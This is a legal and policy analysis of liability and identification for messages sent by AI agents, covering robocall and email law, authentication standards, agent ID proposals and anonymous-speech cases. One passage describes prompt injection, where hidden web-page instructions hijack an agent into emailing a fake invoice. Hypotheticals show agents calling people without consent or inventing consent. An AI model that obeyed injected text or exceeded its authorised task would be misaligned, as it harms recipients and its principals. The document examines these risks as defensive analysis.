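In 2015 the FCC considered several apps and calling services that sent messages for their users. It looked mainly at who had controlled the recipients, the timing and the content:

| Service | What the user decided | What the company decided | Who made the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouMail, which texts people who have left a voicemail | Whether to reply, to which callers, and most of the wording | A link to its website | The user |
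| TextMe, when a user invites friends to the app | Whether to send, when, and to whom | The wording | The user |
| Glide, when it texts everyone in a user's contact list | Little or nothing | The recipients and the wording | Glide |
| Collect-call services | The number, and what to say once connected | A recorded introduction | The user |

The TextMe decision shows that writing a message does not by itself make a company its legal sender. The FCC was uneasy that TextMe wrote its own advertisements, but concluded that users who tapped through the menus had in effect programmed the dialler. The FCC may also treat a platform as having initiated unlawful calls if it knowingly lets clients use its service to make them.

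More than one party can be liable for the same call. In *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire v. Steve Kramer* (2025), voters and a civic group sued over the fake Biden calls. The calling platform Voice Broadcasting and its affiliate Life Corp. argued that they had not initiated the calls. TCPAWorld's *New Hampshire Deepfake Scandal TCPA Lawsuit* (2025) reports that the judge refused to dismiss the case because Voice Broadcasting had allegedly helped refine the message and suggested the sentence that gave out Kathy Sullivan's number. The two companies then accepted a consent judgment, according to Free Speech For People's *Court-Approved Settlement Resolves League of Women Voters’ Robocall Lawsuit* (2025).

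In October 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New Hampshire recommended holding Kramer liable for what both companies had done as his agents, although he had not dialled any numbers. The district judge agreed and ordered him to pay $7,500 to each of three voters, according to The Center Square. Kramer never defended the suit, so nobody argued his side.

Another court kept the texting platform Woosender in a lawsuit because the platform had allegedly set up its customer's texting campaigns, as TCPAWorld's *Platform Liabile for Illegal Calls* (2025) reports. A platform that merely carries its users' messages is much less likely to be held liable.

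### Knowingly helping a violator

The FTC's Telemarketing Sales Rule also covers companies that help with unlawful telemarketing. Under 16 CFR 310.3(b), a company breaks the rule if it gives substantial assistance to a seller or telemarketer while knowing, or deliberately avoiding knowing, that the seller or telemarketer is violating the rule's main provisions. This applies even if the company doesn't place the call or choose anything about it.

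The US government used this provision against XCast Labs, an internet phone company that it accused of carrying illegal robocalls after repeated warnings. That case ended in 2024 with the suspended $10 million penalty.

The rule covers sales calls and requests for charitable donations, but not political campaigning. Private individuals can seldom sue under it, because federal law requires them to have lost more than $50,000. Enforcement therefore depends on the FTC and the states.

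### An agent that has only a goal

Suppose the roofer rents his AI voice agent from a platform, which buys access to a language model from a developer. The agent decides which 200 homeowners to call, when to call and what to say, and it calls them without the required consent.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, distinguish an agent's model, which does the planning, from its harness, the software that turns the model's output into actions. Here the developer supplies the model, while the platform supplies the harness and the phone connection. The tests would probably apply as follows:

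| Test | Roofer | Platform | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physically placed the calls | No | Yes | No |
| Was deeply involved in the calls | Probably not | Probably | Probably not |
| Is liable as the seller | Probably | No | No |
| Knowingly assisted a violator | No, he is the seller | Only if it knew or avoided knowing | Only if it knew or avoided knowing |

The platform is the most likely initiator, because the roofer chose none of the recipients. It could point out that the FCC treated users of YouMail and TextMe as the callers even though those companies sent the messages from their own systems, but those users had chosen who would receive them. The roofer is more like a Glide user whose app texted everyone in his contacts. The result would change if he ran the agent on his own computer with his own phone account, because he would then have placed the calls himself.

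The roofer is probably liable as the seller. A computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense, because agency is a relationship between persons, so a court would ask whether the platform was acting for him. He asked the platform to find him customers and could have stopped it. The FCC thought a seller should answer for a telemarketer it has authorised, even if it never uses its power to supervise. The roofer's best defence is that he authorised a search for work, not calling people, and didn't know about the calls. That defence would fail once he heard complaints and let the AI agent continue.

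The developer is the hardest party to hold liable as the sender. Its model picked the homeowners and wrote every sentence, so a plaintiff could argue that the developer controlled both recipients and content. But the FCC asks who was involved in a specific call, and a developer that sells access to many businesses normally knows nothing about individual calls. A developer that also runs the agent and supplies the phone line is in the same position as the platform.

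Under these tests, a court could also find nobody liable. It might treat the platform as a neutral carrier, accept that the roofer never authorised any calls, and find that the developer knew nothing. Liability under the Telemarketing Sales Rule for assisting a violator would not apply either, because there would be no violator.

### The lawsuit against OpenAI

William Lowry, a Virginia consumer, has tried to hold a model developer, OpenAI, directly liable for texts sent through a company called Fresh Start Group. His complaint also names Twilio, which supplied the phone numbers. He seeks to represent everyone in the United States on the do-not-call registry who received marketing messages generated on an OpenAI platform without having consented to OpenAI sending them.

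Troutman, in *OpenAI Liable for Robocalls/Texts*, sees "massive hurdles" for the suit but thinks it could have some merit if OpenAI knew, or should have known, that customers were using its products for illegal messages. Troutman's estimate of the theoretical damages, more than a trillion dollars, is guesswork because it rests on an impression that businesses use OpenAI's technology for hundreds of millions of calls and texts a day.

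A ruling unrelated to AI could also be a problem for Lowry. In July 2026, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin held that texts are not telephone calls for the purpose of do-not-call lawsuits, according to TCPAWorld. If other courts agree, a claim based on texts to people on the do-not-call registry would fail no matter who sent them.

### Suing a caller who cannot be identified

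Recipients may lose before a court considers any of these tests, because they have to identify the caller. In February 2026 David Cosenza answered a call and heard an artificial-sounding pitch for home security. He asked for a representative, who gave him the web address of a company called 2GIG. Cosenza sued its owner, and the court dismissed the case in August because he had alleged only that the company "or its agents" had called him, according to TCPAWorld's *Defendant and/or Its Agents Is Not Enough* (2026).

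A man in Texas investigated unidentified callers by pretending to be interested in solar panels so that he could book an appointment. He then sued Powur, a solar company, but lost because the court held that he had not plausibly shown that the callers were Powur's agents, as Faegre Drinker's *W.D. Texas Dismisses TCPA Claims at Pleading Stage* (2026) explains.

Other judges are more lenient. In a case against Urban Solar, according to the National Law Review, the judge let the suit continue and left the exact relationship between the companies for discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence. This approach makes more sense for AI agents because the roofer and the platform hold the contracts and logs that show who gave an agent its task, and a homeowner cannot see them before suing.

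### Contracts and chatbots

Contract law has covered automated senders since at least the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which 49 states have adopted. The Act defines an electronic agent as a program that acts or responds without a person reviewing what it does. Two such programs can make a contract even if nobody on either side knew about it. If a roofer's agent offers to repair a gutter for $300 and a homeowner's agent accepts, the roofer and the homeowner may both be bound.

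The parties are bound only if their programs' actions count as their own. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 states this condition explicitly but does not explain when a program's action counts as a person's. The official comments on the Uniform Act treat a program as a tool of the person who uses it. That person would normally be the roofer, but he might deny authorizing the agent to agree a price. Technical proof of what he delegated would then matter. These statutes concern transactions, so they don't settle who is responsible for a political message or for an unwanted call that leads to no deal.

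In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia applied similar reasoning to a false statement. The airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada refused to pay and argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and awarded Moffatt about C$650. The decision does not bind other courts, but few judges are likely to accept the airline's argument.

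Moffatt knew which company he was dealing with because he was on its website, but the recipient of a cold call may not know who is calling. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, describe a "legal attribution gap" in which existing technical protocols can show that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They want a register that ties each agent to a legal person. They probably overstate the gap for a business that openly uses an agent under its own name, since Air Canada lost without such a register. Their argument is stronger when several companies' agents have passed a task between them.

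A company that supplies AI software may also have legal duties of its own, so a platform can't assume that a court will hold only its customer responsible. In Mobley v. Workday (2024), a federal court in California allowed a claim that a vendor of AI software for screening job applicants had acted as the employers' agent, as Blycha and colleagues note. In Taylor v. ConverseNow, another judge there allowed privacy claims against the supplier of an AI assistant that takes pizza orders. The judge treated the supplier as a separate party to the conversation, not as an extension of the restaurant, according to Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025).

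### Principals, platforms or developers

The simplest rule would make principals legally responsible for everything their agents send. The homeowner would need to identify only the roofer, whose name is in the offer. The roofer would have a reason to choose a careful platform, and could not avoid liability by saying his instructions were vague. Without such a rule, a business could strengthen its defence by telling its agent less.

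The main objection is that the roofer can do little to prevent a violation. In 2013 the FCC told sellers to monitor their telemarketers and to make them agree by contract to cover any losses. Dish could insist on that, but a roofer who rents software for a monthly fee has to accept the platform's terms, which may make him cover its losses instead. He also may not be able to pay the $100,000 or more that 200 unlawful calls could cost him.

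Platforms can prevent many violations far more cheaply than their clients can. A platform with 3,000 clients can build in a check against the do-not-call registry once, and make every agent name its client at the start of a call. It can also see when several clients' agents prompt the same complaint. If a client is a fraudster using a false name, the platform may be the only party anyone can find. But a platform that had to pay whenever a client lied about consent might refuse small or new businesses.

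Developer liability makes most sense when the model did something that neither the roofer nor the platform wanted, such as inventing a homeowner's consent. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it, a court would still have to decide what "unintended" means for an agent with a broad goal. The 200 calls served the roofer's purpose, so a developer could argue that they were what he had asked for.

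The RISE Act, a Senate bill, would instead protect developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed certain information about their models. Professionals such as doctors and lawyers would remain liable for how they use AI. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, whose team advised on the draft, tentatively endorsed it but objected that a company could accept liability and keep its specifications secret, according to VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*. The protection does not cover non-professional use, so it might not apply to a private person's assistant.

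On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over alleged cyberattacks involving the company's agents and models, accusing it of developing and testing them without adequate safeguards. The case is not about calls or texts, but a ruling on what safeguards a developer owes the public could influence later suits over messages.

Lawmakers can hold more than one of these parties liable. The FCC's 2013 ruling made sellers liable without releasing their telemarketers, and the same arrangement would work for AI agents. The homeowner could sue the roofer, the platform or both, and the roofer and the platform could then dispute who should pay. The developer would also be liable if its model had failed to follow an instruction from either of them, such as an order not to call anyone on the registry.

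## Email signatures, web signatures and identifiers for AI agents

To hold a roofer responsible for a message his AI agent sent, a homeowner has to connect it to him. Phone companies do this with phone numbers and customer accounts. Email providers use domains, the part of an address after the @ sign. Some AI companies now use domains similarly to identify agents that visit websites. Researchers have also proposed identifiers that an agent would keep whichever service it uses.

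### How email ties a message to a domain

The original email system let anyone write any address in the From line. Three standards now let the recipient's mail provider check that address's domain. All three use the Domain Name System, the internet's public directory, where each domain's owner controls its entries.

Suppose a pharmacy emails a customer. Under the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), the pharmacy publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, and the customer's email provider checks whether the message came from one of them. But SPF checks the domain in a return address that the customer normally doesn't see. A fraudster can pass the SPF check by putting his own domain in the return address and still show the pharmacy's domain in the From line.

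With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the pharmacy's mail server adds a digital signature to the message using a secret key, and the customer's provider checks it with a public key from the pharmacy's directory entry. A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the signed parts, which normally include the text, whereas STIR/SHAKEN covers only a call's routing data. But a DKIM signature may belong to a different domain from the one in the From line.

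DMARC, the third standard, closes both gaps. A message passes DMARC only if it passes SPF or DKIM for a domain that matches the From line. The pharmacy also publishes whether other providers should deliver, quarantine or reject mail that fails. They can send the pharmacy reports on who is using its domain.

Legitimate mail sometimes fails these checks. A forwarded message comes from a server that isn't on the pharmacy's list, and a mailing list that adds a footer invalidates the signature.

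As with signed calls, it makes no difference whether an employee or an AI agent wrote the message, as long as it goes through the pharmacy's own mail system.

### The rules for bulk senders

In February 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to use all three email authentication standards, and Microsoft followed for its consumer mail services in May 2025. Google's rules apply to anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. These senders must also let people unsubscribe from marketing mail with one click and keep the share of messages that recipients report as spam below 0.3 percent. Smaller senders need only SPF or DKIM.

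Google counts every message from the same main domain toward its threshold, regardless of content. A political campaign therefore can't stay under the threshold by having an agent word each email differently, though that might work under the Federal Election Commission's 500-message test. The campaign could spread its email over several domains, but providers tend to distrust new domains with no sending history.

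According to Google, Gmail users received 65 percent fewer unauthenticated messages after the rules took effect, and senders sent 265 billion fewer of them in 2024. This is impressive for a private rule with no fines. Senders complied because they wanted Gmail to deliver their mail. But the figures measure how many senders adopted authentication, not how much fraud it prevented, and a fraudster who buys a domain can set up all three checks as easily as a legitimate sender can.

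### What a domain shows about its owner

A message that passes DMARC came from someone who controls the domain in the From line. If the recipient already knows the pharmacy's domain, that is enough to identify the pharmacy. DMARC helps much less with an unfamiliar sender, because someone who registers "rivera-senate-donations.com" can send authenticated email from it without any connection to Rivera's campaign.

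The company that sold the domain has a name and contact details for the buyer, but may have checked them only lightly. Public lookups have hidden most of these details for private owners since the European Union's data protection law took effect in 2018, so an investigator usually has to ask the seller for them, and may get a false name.

Some domains are more informative. Only verified US government bodies can register a .gov domain, for example. Gmail also shows a blue tick beside the names of some companies that have proved they own the trademark in their logo. But millions of people share gmail.com. If a private person's assistant writes from her Gmail account, authentication shows that Google sent the message, but only Google's records connect the account to her.

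### What US law requires in a commercial email

The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, the main federal law on commercial email, requires senders to identify themselves but not to get recipients' consent. The roofer's agent may email 200 strangers if the From line and routing information aren't misleading. It must label each message as an advertisement, give a valid postal address and offer a way to opt out. The roofer has 10 business days to honour an opt-out request. A post office box counts as a postal address, so the address may not show where he works.

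The Act handles a sender that uses someone else's software better than telephone law does. A business counts as having initiated an email if it intentionally paid or induced another person to send it. The Act exempts companies that merely transmit mail automatically, but only if somebody else chose the recipients or supplied their addresses. A platform whose agent picked the 200 homeowners could not easily claim that exemption. The roofer might still argue that he didn't intentionally pay for the emails, because he thought he was paying for customers.

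Political email is outside the Act because it isn't commercial. Ordinary recipients can't sue. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the states and internet access providers enforce the law, with civil penalties of more than $50,000 per email in FTC cases. In 2024 the security camera company Verkada agreed to pay $2.95 million over allegations that its marketing emails lacked a way to opt out or that it ignored requests to stop. The FTC called this its largest CAN-SPAM penalty. Unlike Verkada, most people who send fraudulent email aren't easy to identify.

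### Agents that sign their web requests

Programs that visit websites usually identify themselves with a short text called the user-agent string. Any program can copy another's string, so a site can't rely on it. Web Bot Auth, which engineers began developing at the Internet Engineering Task Force in 2025, uses a signature to identify the program instead.

The company that operates the agent publishes a public key at a standard address on its own domain. Each time the agent requests a page, it sends a signature that covers the site's name and an expiry time, along with the key's address. The site fetches the key and uses it to check the signature. Someone who copied the signature could not use it on another site, or on the same site after it expired. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests this way, and Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, checks such signatures for its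 customers.

A valid signature shows a shop that OpenAI operates the agent, but not which user sent the agent, just as a phone company's signature doesn't name the caller. The shop could block the agent or complain to OpenAI, but would need OpenAI's records to find the user.

### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

Web Bot Auth does not force an agent to sign its requests. Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity has tested whether a website can use the law to keep out an agent that doesn't identify itself.

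Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can shop for users. Amazon complained that the assistant entered customers' accounts while appearing to be a person using Google Chrome. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competitor that undermined its advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

On 9 March 2026 Maxine Chesney, a federal judge in California, found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, by continuing to access Amazon's systems after Amazon told it to stop. She barred Perplexity from using AI agents on those systems, but an appeals court suspended her order and then threw it out on 4 August.

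The appeal depended on who was accessing Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the shopper's machine. Its assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The judges held that the assistant is a tool, not a person, so the shopper is the one accessing Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help. They acknowledged that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for AI agents, in a passage quoted by EFF, a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case.

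The appeals court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that was inconsistent with data from Perplexity's own servers. Amazon has also blocked Meta's Muse from its store, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026).

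Amazon did not need help finding the responsible party, because the assistant was using a customer's account. What it lacked was an AI disclosure.

The ruling may not protect every shopping agent. If an agent runs on its maker's servers and loads Amazon's pages from there, a court could decide that the maker is accessing the site. Amazon can still set conditions in its terms of service and could require agents to identify themselves.

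Agents have a reason not to sign their requests, because a signature makes them easier to recognise and a shop that wants people to see its advertisements may turn away even a well-behaved agent. Bulk email senders accepted authentication because it got their mail delivered. Web signatures will probably spread among shopping agents only if shops give agents that sign a benefit in return.

### An identifier for each running agent

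An agent may send email, visit websites and make calls using a different account for each. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID that the agent would carry across all these accounts. The ID would refer to an instance, which is roughly one chat session with one user. Two instances of the same product can behave very differently if their users give them different instructions or an attacker hijacks one.

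The ID would combine a code for the AI system with a code for the instance. It would also contain or link to information such as a technical description of the system, a record of past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created this one or that it created. It would not normally include the user's name, which Chan and colleagues suggest attaching only where the stakes are high, and perhaps showing only to government authorities.

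A recipient would need protection against three kinds of fraud. Encrypted connections prevent someone from altering an ID on its way to the recipient, and a digital signature from the company that issued the ID prevents someone else from forging one in that company's name. To prevent someone from attaching a genuine ID to a different agent, the company would have to bind the ID cryptographically to each message. Even a genuine ID could be wrong, for instance if the company had not updated its description of the system.

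In one of the paper's examples, a fraudster's agent creates several sub-agents, perhaps at different AI companies, and tells each to make scam calls. The telephone service stores each sub-agent's ID with its call records. When victims complain, police take the IDs to the AI companies and follow the links back to the first agent and its user.

Chan and colleagues concede that police might find the same user through internet addresses, so the IDs might only save time. A fraudster could also choose AI companies that don't issue IDs, unless the telephone service required them. Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments, mainly with agents that make large payments or contact people. Services would still admit agents without IDs, but could restrict how much they do.

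### Signed permission from the user

An ID identifies an agent without showing that anyone authorised it to act. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, address this by extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect. These are the standards behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google" and the screens on which people let one app read another's calendar. The proposal uses three tokens, which are small digital records that a service can verify:

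| Token | What it contains |
|---|---|
| User ID token | Information about the user, signed by the identity provider where the user logs in |
| Agent ID token | Information about the agent, such as its identifier, abilities and limitations |
| Delegation token | The user's signed permission for that agent, with its limits and expiry date |

The delegation token refers to the other two, so nobody can attach the permission to a different user or agent without the check failing.

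Suppose the roofer wants his agent to find customers by email. One message might pass through the system like this:

1. The roofer logs in to an identity provider that has checked his business details. It issues his user ID token.
2. He registers the agent with the provider. The agent ID token names the platform that runs the agent and gives this instance its own number.
3. He signs a delegation token. It lets the agent email up to 50 homeowners in his county before Friday and offer gutter repairs for up to $500. It doesn't allow phone calls.
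4. The agent writes to a homeowner and gives the email to a sending service, along with the tokens. The service checks the signatures and the expiry date, and confirms that the roofer hasn't cancelled the permission. This is the agent's 31st email, so the service sends it, with a DKIM signature for the roofer's domain.
5. The homeowner's mail provider checks the domain as it would for any email. She sees the roofer's address but not the tokens, because email has no standard way to carry or display them.
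6. She complains to the sending service. The tokens in its records lead to the platform, which has the agent's logs, and to the identity provider, which knows the roofer.

The service can enforce the limit of 50 by counting, but it can't easily tell whether the agent exaggerated the damage to the homeowner's gutters. South and colleagues accept that permissions work better for specific resources, such as files and accounts, than for open-ended tasks. They propose having a language model translate the user's plain instructions into fixed rules, which the user approves and ordinary software enforces. Users might miss errors in the translation, or tire of approval requests and approve everything.

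The chain also creates a privacy risk, because the identity provider could see every service the agent uses and build a detailed picture of the roofer's business. Credentials that he holds himself and shows directly to each service would reveal less.

In court, the delegation token could settle whether the roofer had authorised emails or only asked for more work. But he could also use it to avoid responsibility, by signing a narrow permission, letting the agent phone people anyway and keeping the customers it brought him. A court should therefore treat the token as evidence of what he authorised, not as a limit on his liability.

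### Registers, and proof without a name

A public register could connect an agent to its owner without relying on a login company. Blycha and colleagues propose one similar to a company register, in which each entry would come with machine-readable legal terms. Software would check these terms whenever the agent acted, and revoking the agent's authority would serve as a "legal kill switch". They also argue that organisations should admit only registered agents.

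This approach has the same weakness as company registers, which contain many shell companies. An agent registered to a shell company would have a valid entry, but its owner would have no assets to pay damages. Someone would have to check the people behind each entry, as phone companies are supposed to check their customers.

A register need not reveal the owner's name to everyone. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype, BAID, that binds an agent to a verified person while hiding who that person is. An approved institution first checks the user's identity and issues a signed credential. The user then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which proves mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The proof can show, for example, that the user has passed an identity check and is an adult. The user records this proof of identity and the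 agent on a blockchain, a shared ledger that nobody can alter unnoticed.

BAID also checks who is operating the agent and what program it is running. The agent compares its operator's biometric data, such as a fingerprint, with a stored template. When it contacts a shop, it produces a second proof that it is running the registered program. The shop can check this proof within milliseconds.

This design suits a private person better than a business. A pharmacy has no fingerprint, so an employee would have to supply one, and that employee might leave. The proof also wouldn't give a homeowner with a complaint the user's name. She or a court would have to get it from the institution that checked the user, and the system would need rules on when the institution must reveal it.

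A register also needs a way to detect changes to an agent. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) point out that under some existing proposals an owner could register a harmless agent and then secretly replace its model. They propose recording a digital fingerprint of the model and comparing the agent's later behaviour with its declared performance. But honest companies update their models often, so a change in behaviour would not by itself prove fraud.

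### What is in use and what is proposed

The systems that companies already use mostly identify a domain or an operator. Most of those that would identify the person behind an agent are still research:

| System | What a successful check shows | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SPF, DKIM and DMARC | The domain in the From line authorised the email | In wide use |
| Web Bot Auth | A particular company operates the agent | In use at some AI companies and websites |
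| IDs for AI systems | Which running copy of an agent acted | Proposal |
| Delegation tokens | A particular user gave the agent permission | Proposal, based on login standards in wide use |
| Register of legal persons | Who is legally responsible for the agent | Proposal |
| BAID | A verified but unnamed person is bound to the agent | Prototype |

Companies can also buy systems, such as Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, that identify the agents they run. These are useful inside the company, but a stranger who receives an email from an agent can't use them to look up the agent.

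In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues concluded that identity systems for agents were at an early stage and that it was too soon to judge whether they would be effective or practical at scale. They listed cost, compatibility with existing systems and resistance to tampering as unsolved problems. Progress since then has been modest. In August 2026, an Australian government-funded study by Reid and colleagues still listed agent identity standards among the gaps. According to Kurtz and Krawiecka's *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), the US standards agency, NIST, started a project on agent identity in 2026.

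### When one agent hires another

The roofer's agent might pass the job of writing emails to a second agent at another company. The simplest way is to give the second agent a copy of the first agent's credentials. The sending service then can't tell which agent wrote to the homeowner, and the second agent can do everything the roofer allowed the first to do.

South and colleagues suggest that the second agent should state its understanding of its limits in a fixed format. The first agent or the roofer would approve that statement, and the second agent would later provide a record of what it did. If the roofer's agent had 50 emails to send and handed over 10, the second agent's permission should cover only those 10.

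No widely used standard yet makes this possible across companies. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of the field, explains that OAuth assumes a person is present to consent and that authority passes only once, from one app to one service. If one agent delegates to a second and the second to a third, no production-ready standard lets every service along the way trace the permission back to the person who gave it. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes a way to record such chains, but services would have to adopt it before the homeowner could benefit.

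Until then, each company could keep its own record of who gave it the task. An investigator would have to go from one company to the next, as in a telephone traceback, and could lose the trail at the first company that kept no records.

### Stolen, rented and hijacked credentials

A signature shows that someone used the right key, but that person may not be the key's owner. Kurtz and Krawiecka warn that the keys software uses to log in to other services often last a long time and give broad access, and that state-backed hackers already steal them. A thief with the roofer's key could send thousands of emails that pass every check. Permissions that expire within hours would limit the damage, and the roofer would need a quick way to cancel a key. Chan and colleagues warn that people may trust an ID too much and accuse its innocent owner, so he would also need a way to show that he had reported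 the theft.

Renting is harder to prevent because the owner cooperates. A fraudster could pay people with clean records to register agents for him. BAID's fingerprint check would stop a thief from starting someone else's agent, but not a paid accomplice who starts it himself and hands over control. Chan and colleagues think people may be reluctant to lend an ID because doing so puts their own reputation at risk. That risk probably won't deter someone who needs the money and never expects to use an agent. Making the registered owner liable for the agent's messages would be a stronger deterrent, and would at least give investigators a real person to question.

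Attackers can also take control of an agent without compromising its credentials. In a prompt injection, they hide instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. Bengio and colleagues reported that attackers given ten attempts succeeded about half the time against models released up to July 2025. If the roofer's agent followed such an instruction and emailed a fake invoice, the tokens would correctly show that he had authorised the agent to send email, but not whether he wanted that email sent. The limit of 50 recipients would still apply, because the sending service enforces it regardless of what the agent decides.

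### Models that people run themselves

Many of these proposals rely on the company that runs an agent to issue its ID or keep its logs. But anyone can download an open-weight model and run an agent on it without such a company. Open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones in late 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, and can write convincing messages to strangers.

A privately run agent still needs a mail server, a phone number or an account on someone's platform to reach people. The company that supplies any of these can require identification without knowing which model the customer uses. Gmail already does this in part, because its rules for bulk senders apply to the sending domain, whatever software wrote the email.

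If services required an agent ID, honest people who run their own models would need an easy way to get one. Otherwise they would have to use a large AI company or lose access. South and colleagues say that self-hosted agents can use delegation tokens too. Chan and colleagues suggest copying Let's Encrypt, a free service that automatically issues the certificates websites use for secure connections. A similar issuer would make agent IDs cheap, but Let's Encrypt's standard check only confirms that an applicant controls a domain or internet address. If agent certificates were issued on the same terms, a service would learn no more about an agent's owner from a certificate than from an email domain.

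## Anonymous speech, privacy and the limits of compulsory identification

An identifier that always led to a named person would make it easier to hold someone responsible for an agent's messages, but it would also end anonymity that people use lawfully. In the United States, the First Amendment protects anonymous speech, particularly about politics. The amendment restricts only governments, so mobile carriers can refuse texts from businesses that haven't registered with 10DLC, the carriers' own system. If Congress made the same registration compulsory, senders could challenge it in court.

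### What the Supreme Court has decided

In Talley v. California (1960), the Supreme Court struck down a 1932 Los Angeles ordinance that required every handbill to show the name and address of whoever produced it and whoever had it distributed. A court had fined Talley $10 for handing out leaflets that urged a boycott of businesses selling goods from employers who discriminated by race. The leaflets gave an organisation's name, post office box and telephone number but named no person. Justice Hugo Black wrote that fear of reprisal might deter people from peacefully discussing important public matters. The city said it wanted to catch fraud and libel, but the ordinance covered every handbill, and Black left open whether a narrower one would be lawful.

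Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax at a public meeting in Ohio in 1988. She signed some with her name and others "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio fined her $100 because its law required a name and address on election literature. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the fine by seven votes to two in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). The Court applied "exacting scrutiny", which required Ohio to show that its law was narrowly tailored to an overriding state interest. Ohio argued that names help voters judge a leaflet and deter fraud. The Court replied that an unknown private citizen's name does little to help readers judge a leaflet, and that Ohio already had laws against false election statements. Justice Antonin Scalia pointed out in dissent that every state except California had some form of this rule.

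The village of Stratton, also in Ohio, required a permit from the mayor to promote a cause door to door. The permit was free, and the mayor's office apparently issued one to anyone who filled in the form. Jehovah's Witnesses refused to apply, and one told the trial court that asking a town for permission to preach would be almost "an insult to God". The U.S. Supreme Court ruled eight to one against the village in *Watchtower Bible & Tract Society v. Village of Stratton* (2002). The Court objected that applicants lost their anonymity, because anyone could inspect the forms, and that a person who decided on a Saturday to campaign had to wait for the office to open. It suggested that a permit required only for selling and fundraising might have been lawful.

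In Citizens United v. FEC (2010), which allowed corporations to spend freely on elections, eight justices also upheld a requirement that the group's television advertisements for a film attacking Hillary Clinton say who was responsible for them. The Court again called its test exacting scrutiny, but this version was easier to pass because the rule needed only a "substantial relation" to a "sufficiently important" interest. The Court held that voters' interest in knowing who was speaking about a candidate just before an election was enough. The same interest had not justified requiring McIntyre, an individual distributing leaflets, to identify herself. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had written in that case that a state might still require names in "other, larger circumstances".

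In Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants (2020), the lead opinion applied strict scrutiny to the robocall ban's exemption for calls to collect government debt. Strict scrutiny requires a law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest.

| Case | What the rule required or banned | Result | Level of scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talley (1960) | Names and addresses on all handbills | Struck down | None stated |
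| McIntyre (1995) | Names and addresses on election literature | Struck down | Exacting, in its stricter form |
| Watchtower (2002) | A permit for door-to-door advocacy | Struck down for religious and political speech | Left undecided |
| Citizens United (2010) | Disclaimers on broadcast election advertisements | Upheld | Exacting, in its milder form |
| Barr (2020) | Automated calls to mobile phones, except to collect government debts | Exemption removed, ban kept | Strict, for the exemption |

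### Registering before an agent speaks

Suppose a teacher decides one weekend to have her AI assistant email 40 neighbours about a school tax. Courts would probably strike down a law that made her register the assistant first, as they did Stratton's permit requirement. Online registration could remove the delay, but she would still have to give her name to an official before speaking.

A registration law for commercial agents would have a much better chance, because the Court left open the possibility of one in Watchtower and gives advertising less protection than political speech. A law for bulk senders might survive even if it covered political messages. The village of Stratton had no evidence of a special crime problem linked to canvassers, whereas the government could point to billions of dollars in fraud by phone and text. Bulk senders can also reach far more people in an afternoon than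 a canvasser can.

The FCC's proposed checks on phone customers would apply whatever the customers wanted to say, so courts would probably use intermediate scrutiny, under which a rule must serve an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. The FCC also asked whether high-volume customers should have to state what they will use the service for, and gave "political campaign" as an example. That requirement would be more open to legal challenge. Stratton's form also asked applicants to describe their cause. Answering might harm tenants organising anonymously against a powerful landlord, though it would not harm Rivera's Senate campaign.

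### Naming the responsible party in each message

Citizens United makes it fairly safe to require a disclaimer from Rivera's committee or a political action committee. McIntyre protects the teacher if she writes the emails herself. Her protection is less clear if she uses an agent, because the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished writing from spending. It said that identifying who wrote a personal leaflet "reveals unmistakably the content of her thoughts", while reporting how much someone spent reveals far less.

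If the teacher reads and approves 40 emails, they are as personal as McIntyre's leaflets. If she pays for an agent that writes to 50,000 voters and never looks at the results, she is more like someone who buys advertising. A threshold based on spending or the number of recipients would separate these cases better than one based on similar wording. For example, Ohio's old law exempted personal correspondence "not reproduced by machine for general distribution", which might have covered 50,000 emails that were all worded differently.

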